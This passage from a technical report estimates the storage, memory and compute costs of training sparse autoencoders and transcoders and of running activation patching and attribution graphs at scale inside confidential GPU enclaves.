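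Replay sends as much data back to the GPU as storing everything does, because the data crosses the link again on every pass. At 10 GB/s, the copying takes about half an hour in total, spread over seven hours of training on one GPU. Replay would use about a sixth as much GPU time, for the model and the autoencoder combined, as either storing everything or recomputing.

### Smaller numbers instead of fewer activations

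Compression can shrink the buffer further, at the cost of small errors in every activation. Yeung measured the effect by training one autoencoder on the original activations and another on a compressed copy, with the same random seed and the same order of data. The test then counted how many features of the first reappeared in the second. These are the results for GPT-2:

| Stored form | Size compared with 16-bit | Features that reappeared | Variance left unexplained |
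|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 59% | 0.1355 |
| 8-bit, standardized | 50% | 53% | 0.1356 |
| 4-bit, standardized | 25% | 38% | 0.1359 |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 25% | 16% | 0.1968 |
| Reduced to 256 dimensions (PCA) | 33% | 8% | 0.3640 |
| Uncompressed, different seed | – | 23% | 0.1355 |

The percentages are less alarming than they look because the test is extremely sensitive. Changing one number in a million by the smallest possible amount lowered the count to 70.5%. The different-seed result is the fairer comparison because researchers accept that much variation every time they train an autoencoder.

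By that standard, 4-bit storage works only if the program first standardizes each position in the vector by subtracting its average and dividing by its typical spread. A few positions hold much larger values than the rest, so with one scale per token, they use up most of the 16 available levels and the other values round to almost zero. The damage was worse in Pythia, a larger model, where 4-bit storage without standardizing kept 0.8% to 2.8% of the features, compared with 16% to 18% when training with a new seed.

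Reconstruction error does not reveal the milder damage. It hardly changed between 16-bit and standardized 4-bit storage, even though the share of features that reappeared fell from 59% to 38%. Yeung's largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so a team should repeat the test on its own model before relying on 4-bit storage. Yeung's calibration method takes four extra training runs. *CLT-Forge* offers similar 8-bit compression for cross-layer transcoders.

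The program should restore the 4-bit activations to full precision on the GPU. On an A100, training from 4-bit files reached 129,000 activations per second this way and 93,000 when the CPU did the conversion. The best speed from 32-bit files was 119,000. An enclave should benefit more, because 4-bit activations need only a quarter of the data transfer over the encrypted link that 16-bit ones do, but nobody has tested this. For the example model, 4-bit storage would reduce the 160-million-activation buffer from 2.3 TB to about 570 GB, which fits alongside the model in the GPU memory of eight B200s.

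Using the saved space for more text may not help. Yeung stored 79 million activations in 4-bit in the space that 20 million take up in 16-bit, and the autoencoders trained on the two sets were equally good. This agrees with Koriagin and colleagues' ratio, which implies that a dictionary of 12,288 features needs only about 15 million activations.

### Training on several GPUs

An autoencoder with 131,072 features fits on one GPU, but a larger one may need several. Asad and Grunseid measured what confidential mode costs when eight B200s train a language model together:

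| Language model | Protection off | Protection on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s per step | 15.8 s per step | 13% |
| Mixture of experts, 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s per step | 2.40 s per step | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s per step | 18.0 s per step | 24% |

They attribute the whole increase, which they summarise as 10% to 13% in 16-bit, to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Calculations and memory ran at normal speed. The 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one even without protection, so they recommend 16-bit for confidential training.

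Autoencoder training could lose much less than this. If each GPU trains its own autoencoder, there is no traffic between them to encrypt. If all eight share one autoencoder, the loss depends on how they divide the work. In data parallelism, every GPU holds the whole autoencoder and trains on different activations, and the GPUs must combine their gradients after each step. The gradients for 1.88 billion parameters take up 3.8 GB in 16-bit. Combining them takes about 24 ms at the 156 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode, compared with only about 10 ms for the calculations.

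Alternatively, each GPU can hold a share of the features. The GPUs then exchange the batch and their partial reconstructions, about 59 MB each in 16-bit, which should take less than a millisecond in total. Lieberum and colleagues preferred this layout for all but their smallest autoencoders because combining gradients had so much overhead, and encryption is a further reason to use it.

The language-model tests also don't measure the time spent loading activations over the encrypted link. With a badly designed loader, autoencoder training could slow by more than 13%.

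Tools that cover many layers need even more care because their input grows in proportion to the number of layers and their parameter count grows with the square of that number, according to Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope 2. A cross-layer transcoder for the example model reads 1.75 MB per token, so a single CUDA context at 10 GB/s could supply fewer than 6,000 tokens per second. Google DeepMind spread the parameters over many chips, kept data parallelism to a minimum, and started the multi-layer tools from trained single-layer ones to save time.

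### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on how often the study will use each activation:

reuse count = passes over the data × number of autoencoders

Storing an activation saves time if writing it once and reading it back for each use takes less time than rerunning the model. The example model, using the whole machine, takes 71 µs to produce one activation. Even a network volume at 1 GB/s takes only about 14 µs each to write and read it, so storage saves time from the second use. For a small model that produces a million activations per second, or one every 1 µs, recomputing would be faster than using that volume.

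| Situation | Best choice |
|---|---|
| The model is expensive to run, and about 1,200 activations per feature fit in GPU memory | Replay from GPU memory |
| The model is expensive to run, and the buffer fits only on disk | Store and replay |
| Rare features matter, or the dictionary may grow later, and there is plenty of disk space | Store everything |
| The model is cheap to run, or no stored activations are allowed | Produce during training |

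A team with no disk and too little GPU memory for the full buffer could combine two of the methods by filling the free memory with activations, training on them a few times, and then replacing them with new ones. Koriagin and colleagues list this kind of refreshing as future work, so its effect on quality is unknown.

Idle GPUs are one of three problems that can show a team has chosen badly. They usually mean that the loader is too slow. In place of the tracing tools that confidential mode disables, the team can time a thousand training steps on one batch kept in GPU memory, then a thousand with the real loader. If the second run takes much longer, the team should look for 32-bit files, CPU decompression or copies on the main thread before buying faster storage.

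Another is a large number of dead features, which never activate on any token. He et al. reduced the number of dead features by allowing many features to be active at the start of training, then lowering that limit over the first tenth of the run. If dead features appear with replay but not in a run of the same length on fresh activations, the buffer probably has too little variety or needs better shuffling.

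The last is poor reconstruction of activations the autoencoder has never seen. Koriagin and colleagues set aside a million activations for this test, which would take 14 GB for the example model. The test activations should come from texts that are not in the buffer. If the error keeps falling on the buffer but stops falling on the test activations, the study needs more text. If both errors stay high, the autoencoder needs longer training or a larger dictionary.

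## Running attribution over many prompts

A trained autoencoder shows which features are active while a model answers, but many of those features have no effect on the answer. Attribution estimates how much each feature affects it. Attribution methods differ most in how many times the model has to run for each prompt. A method that takes one minute per prompt takes about a week for ten thousand prompts.

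The calculations below use the example model at Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second, with 100-token prompts unless otherwise stated.

### Activation patching

The most direct method is to change an activation inside the model and measure the effect on its output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A researcher changes "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt, so that the answer is "Sacramento", then runs the model and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the Dallas prompt again, replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Oakland run, and measures how far the output shifts from "Austin" towards "Sacramento".

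Every replacement needs its own forward pass. A 100-token prompt has 6,100 activations to test across 61 layers, which takes the example model about 44 seconds. Ten thousand such prompts would take five days. Testing single features takes even longer because there are more of them. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) says this approach takes a lot of compute even for small models.

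Activation patching needs very little storage, though. The saved run takes 87 MB, and the researcher can delete it after computing the 6,100 scores, which take 24 KB. Patching also needs only forward passes, so a fast serving program can run it with a hook much like the one for steering. A batch of 8,192 tokens holds 81 patched copies of the prompt.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all 6,100 effects at once. The researcher runs the model forwards on both prompts and then backwards on the first, and calculates:

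estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is an activation from the first prompt, a′ is the corresponding activation from the second, and m is the output of interest, such as the logit for Austin minus the logit for Sacramento. One backward pass computes the gradient ∂m/∂a for every layer and token.

Attribution takes about as much work as three forward passes instead of 6,100. Ten thousand prompts would take about four minutes at the serving program's speed, and well under an hour in software ten times slower. The two sets of activations and the gradients together take 262 MB per prompt, plus the temporary data that any backward pass needs.

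The formula is a first-order estimate, so it assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from a to a′. This assumption can be badly wrong for a large change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) proposes a second-order correction that also accounts for how the gradient changes.

Mixtures of experts cause a different kind of error. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, point out that a change in one layer can make later routers choose different experts. The output then jumps, and a gradient gives no warning of it. They tested this by swapping experts in Qwen3.6, which has 35 billion parameters, and Gemma 4, which has 26 billion. Each method had to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of swaps:

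| Method | Share of the true top five found, Qwen3.6 | Share found, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 54% | 63% |
| Second-order estimate in five steps | 63% | 78% |
| Xu and colleagues' method, which also predicts expert switches | 79% | 83% |

When Xu and colleagues kept the later experts fixed, the second-order method's error almost disappeared, although the swaps still had over 90% of their usual effect. This is strong evidence that expert switching causes most of the error. Their own method currently takes more computation than running each swap, so it can't yet replace attribution patching as a quick filter.

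The tests covered expert swaps at three layers, not changes to the residual stream, but the example model is also a mixture of experts and probably has the same problem. A sensible precaution is to make a generous shortlist with attribution patching and then check it with activation patching. Checking the top 100 activations for each of ten thousand prompts would take about two hours.

### Attribution graphs

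Patching measures each component's effect on the output, while an attribution graph shows the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds one by replacing the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the most likely output tokens, and "error nodes", which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

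For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge weight is:

edge = a_s × Σ (d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ e_t)

- a_s is how strongly the source feature is active.
- d_s,ℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, which is what the feature adds to that layer's output.
- e_t is the target's encoder vector, the direction that the target responds to.
- J_ℓ is the Jacobian, a matrix that carries the target's sensitivity back from the place where it reads the residual stream to the place where the source writes.

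The sum covers every layer from the source's layer up to the one before the target's. With a single-layer transcoder, the source has only one decoder vector, so no sum is needed.

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the Jacobian with the attention patterns, normalization and MLP outputs fixed at their values for the prompt. This makes every remaining effect linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. According to Hanna and colleagues, one backward pass from a target gives its edges from all earlier nodes, so a graph needs one pass per target rather than one per edge.

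This design should work well for mixture-of-experts models. The backward pass never goes through the MLPs, so it doesn't need the experts' weights, and expert switching can't distort the gradients. However, the transcoder has to imitate all the experts in a layer, and the graph cannot show why the router selected particular experts.

The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the results with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, high enough for the graphs to suggest explanations but not to confirm them. Graphs also leave out why attention moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cover this.

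### The size of a graph

Ameisen and colleagues found about a hundred active features per token. At that rate, a 100-token prompt has 10,000 active features. The example model adds 6,100 error nodes, one for each layer and token, as well as 100 input tokens and up to ten output tokens. The edge matrix has a row for each target and a column for each source:

targets = 10,000 + 10 = 10,010

sources = 10,000 + 6,100 + 100 = 16,200

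10,010 × 16,200 × 4 bytes ≈ 649 MB

Ten thousand prompts would therefore fill 6.5 TB.

Most of that space holds zeros or tiny effects. An edge's source must be in an earlier layer than its target, and at the same token or an earlier one, so only about a quarter of the entries, or 41 million, can be edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and the strongest edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, or about 81,000 edges here. If each edge takes 12 bytes (two node numbers and a weight), the graph shrinks to about 1 MB, and ten thousand graphs take 10 GB.

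The matrix grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 1,000 tokens, one unpruned graph takes 65 GB and ten thousand take 648 TB. The open-source library that Hanna and colleagues describe, also called circuit-tracer, lets users limit the number of features to keep the matrix smaller. The default limit on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page is 7,500 features, which would reduce the 1,000-token matrix to about 5 GB. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start at the output and expand only the most influential nodes, so they never build the full graph.

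Computing time grows just as quickly. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, the 10,010 passes for a 100-token prompt take 71 seconds, and ten thousand prompts take eight days. Skipping the experts should shorten these times. A full graph for one 1,000-token prompt would take two hours, or nine minutes with the limit of 7,500 features. Ameisen and colleagues used only 260 prompts to evaluate their graphs because generating them took so much computation.

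### What accumulates over ten thousand prompts

| What researchers keep | One prompt | Ten thousand prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score for every layer and token | 24 KB | 244 MB |
| Graph reduced to token-to-token effects | 40 KB | 400 MB |
| Pruned graph | 1 MB | 10 GB |
| Residual stream, all layers | 87 MB | 874 GB |
| Both sets of activations and the gradients from attribution patching | 262 MB | 2.6 TB |
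| Unpruned graph, cross-layer transcoder | 649 MB | 6.5 TB |
| Unpruned graph, single-layer transcoders with 10 active features per token in each layer | 16 GB | 164 TB |
| All the gradients computed for a graph | 875 GB | 8.8 PB |

The last row shows why a program must convert each gradient into edges immediately and then discard it. The second row follows *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which adds up the effects between all features at each pair of tokens. These totals show which part of a prompt influenced the answer, but they leave out the features that would explain how.

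Attribution over many prompts can also be fully automatic. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2025) discovered thousands of circuits for behaviours they had also identified with software. Storing unpruned graphs makes even less sense when nobody will look at each one by hand.

Researchers also need examples of text that activates each feature, or they can't tell what the nodes mean. Each transcoder needs only one set of examples, however many prompts are run. With 65,536 features in each of 61 layers, the example model has 4 million features. Storing 20 passages of 100 tokens for each, at six bytes per token for the word and the feature's strength, takes 48 GB. Storing only the passages' locations takes less than 1 GB. The *CLT-Forge* library collects the examples in one pass over the text. Each worker handles some of the features and keeps only their strongest examples in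 GPU memory.

### The size of the transcoders

For the largest models, the transcoder is a bigger obstacle than the graphs. Each layer of a cross-layer transcoder has one encoder, plus a decoder for its own layer and every later one:

parameters = width × features per layer × (layers + layers × (layers + 1) / 2)

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. With 65,536 features per layer, the formula gives:

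Llama-3.2-1B: 2,048 × 65,536 × (16 + 136) ≈ 20 billion

example model: 7,168 × 65,536 × (61 + 1,891) ≈ 917 billion

(*CLT-Forge* gives a slightly lower formula, which leaves out the decoders for each feature's own layer. Its figure of 27.4 billion for the Llama model assumes a dictionary 1.5 times as large.)

Single-layer transcoders need only one encoder and one decoder per layer, so their total size grows linearly with the number of layers rather than quadratically.

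| Transcoder | Parameters | Using it, in 16-bit | Training it, at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, single-layer | 4.3 billion | 8.6 GB | 69 GB |
| Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer | 20 billion | 41 GB | 326 GB |
| Example model, single-layer | 57 billion | 115 GB | 917 GB, or 15 GB for one layer at a time |
| Example model, cross-layer | 917 billion | 1.8 TB | 14.7 TB |

The example model's cross-layer transcoder would be almost as large as the model, and training it would take more than ten machines with eight B200s each. Even a transcoder of this size may be too small, since Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With 30 million features, the example model's transcoder would have 6.9 trillion parameters.

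Cross-layer transcoders produce smaller graphs, although they are larger themselves. A concept that persists through 20 layers can be a single cross-layer feature, while single-layer transcoders may represent it 20 times. Google DeepMind trained single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 to use about 10 or about 100 features per token in each layer. At 10 per layer, the example model would have 610 active features per token instead of 100, and one unpruned graph would take 16 GB instead of 649 MB. At 100 per layer, the graph would take about 1.5 TB. Ameisen and colleagues also found that, for the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders performed at least as well as single-layer ones. That comparison assumes enough memory to train them, which an enclave is likely to lack.

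Covering fewer layers saves memory too. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that places autoencoders in the residual stream only at intervals. For the example model, six autoencoders with 131,072 features each would take 23 GB, but the graph would omit everything between those layers. Memory can also run short with smaller models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers only the first six of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers in its main graphs because of memory constraints in the early experiments.

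### Training one with CLT-Forge

*CLT-Forge* trained the 20-billion-parameter transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, using eight H100s. The transcoder reproduces about 75% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs.

The attribution runs used feature sharding, the layout that Lieberum and colleagues preferred for large autoencoders. Each GPU holds a share of the features and all their decoders, which takes about 41 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. With data parallelism, every GPU would need the full 326 GB, four times the memory of an H100.

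The developers also compressed the stored activations by rounding them to 8-bit integers and applying zstd, a general-purpose compression method. They report that this cut the cache from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, a factor of five. But they also give the method's best compression ratio as 3.6, which would leave 5.6 TB. The 20 TB figure is also hard to explain, since 16-bit inputs and outputs for 16 layers and 300 million tokens should take 39 TB. The 3.6 ratio is safer for planning, and would reduce the example model's 525 TB to about 146 TB.

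The rounding adds 12.5% reconstruction error, which is high for 8-bit storage. A likely cause is that the library uses one scale for a whole layer. Standardizing each position first, as Yeung did, might reduce the error.

*CLT-Forge* also plots how often training has to reuse the stored activations before storing them saves time. More parallel workers bring this break-even point down because they fill the cache sooner. For one worker, the calculation is:

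break-even uses = (c + w) / (c − r)

Here c is the time to compute one token's activations, w the time to write them and r the time to read them back. In the example model, c is 71 µs, and each token's inputs and outputs across all layers take 1.75 MB. Reading these from local drives at 20 GB/s takes 87 µs, which is longer than recomputing them, so storage never saves time. With 3.6-fold compression, r falls to 24 µs and w is 49 µs at a write speed of 10 GB/s, so storage breaks even at 2.6 uses. By contrast, storage for a single-layer autoencoder saved time from the second use even on a slow network volume.

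### The largest models so far

The largest models traced so far are probably Anthropic's, though it doesn't publish their sizes. Ameisen and colleagues developed their method on an 18-layer research model and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods it tried in its alignment assessment. For the later Mythos Preview, it used a simpler method, according to the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability*. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and used gradients to find the features that mattered. An outside evaluator could copy that approach with far fewer resources than a full graph requires.

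Public work covers much smaller models. Anthropic announced circuit-tracer in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and later that year Hanna and colleagues reported using it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The tool's PyPI page now lists single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture-of-experts model. Google DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

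*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces how Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters plan ahead, for example when choosing a rhyme. The experiments need at least 40 GB of GPU memory and take about a day on one H200, and the paper recommends 3 TB of disk space. It describes open-source work on circuits in models above 8 billion parameters as still rare.

Xu and colleagues (November 2026) used gradient attribution without transcoders on a 35-billion-parameter model. This report's example model is almost 30 times larger.

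### Running attribution in an enclave

None of the enclave pilots and benchmarks described so far included attribution, so its speed in an enclave has to be estimated from how long each of its steps takes.

The first difficulty is software, because serving programs can't run backward passes. Hanna and colleagues' library can, but it is designed for models that fit on a single GPU. Its alternative backend, nnsight, supports more models but is slower and, at least in their version, can't move parts of the model off the GPU during attribution. A team studying a trillion-parameter model would have to write its own program to spread the backward pass over eight GPUs, and both parties would have to approve that program.

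The program should also process targets in batches. In eager mode, confidential mode might add about 30 ms to every pass. 10,010 separate backward passes would then add five minutes per prompt, or 35 days for ten thousand prompts. The library's default of 256 targets per batch cuts this to 40 passes, which would add about 1.2 seconds per prompt.

Transcoders that don't fit in GPU memory have to cross the encrypted link. Single-layer transcoders, at 115 GB in total, fit beside the 4-bit example model. The encoders of cross-layer transcoders also fit, at 57 GB, but the decoders take up 1.8 TB and do not. Hanna and colleagues keep decoders on disk by default, and Decode Research's *Releases* page describes "lazy" loading, which fetches only the rows that a prompt uses. An active feature in the example model has 31 decoder vectors on average, so the vectors for 10,000 active features take up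 4.4 GB.

| How the decoders reach the GPU | Data per prompt | Time per prompt, one context | Ten thousand prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decoders, every time | 1.8 TB | 3 minutes | 3 weeks |
| Active features only, one vector per copy | 4.4 GB | 11 seconds | 30 hours |
| Active features only, in large copies | 4.4 GB | 0.4 seconds | 74 minutes |

Lazy loading therefore makes offloading practical, provided the program gathers the vectors in CPU memory before sending them. The times exclude reading from the encrypted disk, where thousands of small reads could take longer than the copy. Keeping the decoders in CPU memory would avoid those reads, but they would nearly fill 2 TB of memory.

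Training a cross-layer transcoder inside an enclave would be much harder. Split over ten machines, a batch of 4,096 tokens takes about 0.5 seconds to compute. But each machine also has to receive the batch's 7.2 GB of activations and exchange 3.6 GB of partial results in each direction. At 10 GB/s these transfers take about 1.4 seconds, so the GPUs would be idle most of the time unless each machine spread the traffic over several links.

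Graphs are easier to handle. An unpruned 649 MB matrix crosses the link in 65 ms, and all ten thousand take 11 minutes, so a study of short prompts could keep them with 6.5 TB of encrypted disk. At 1,000 tokens, pruning before storage is necessary. It is best to prune on the GPU, where the matrix already is, and to save the prompt and pruning settings so researchers can rebuild a graph if a reviewer questions what was removed.

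Researchers then have to read the graphs. The library's viewer originally loaded its feature examples from Hugging Face, a public website that an enclave with restricted network access could not reach. Version 0.5.0, released in April 2026, can load them from a local folder instead. If the viewer stays inside the enclave, every screen it sends to a researcher is an export that needs a rule. If researchers export pruned graphs instead, moving the 10 GB for ten thousand prompts would take more than three months under the earlier example cap of 100 MB a day, so they would have to choose which graphs to export.
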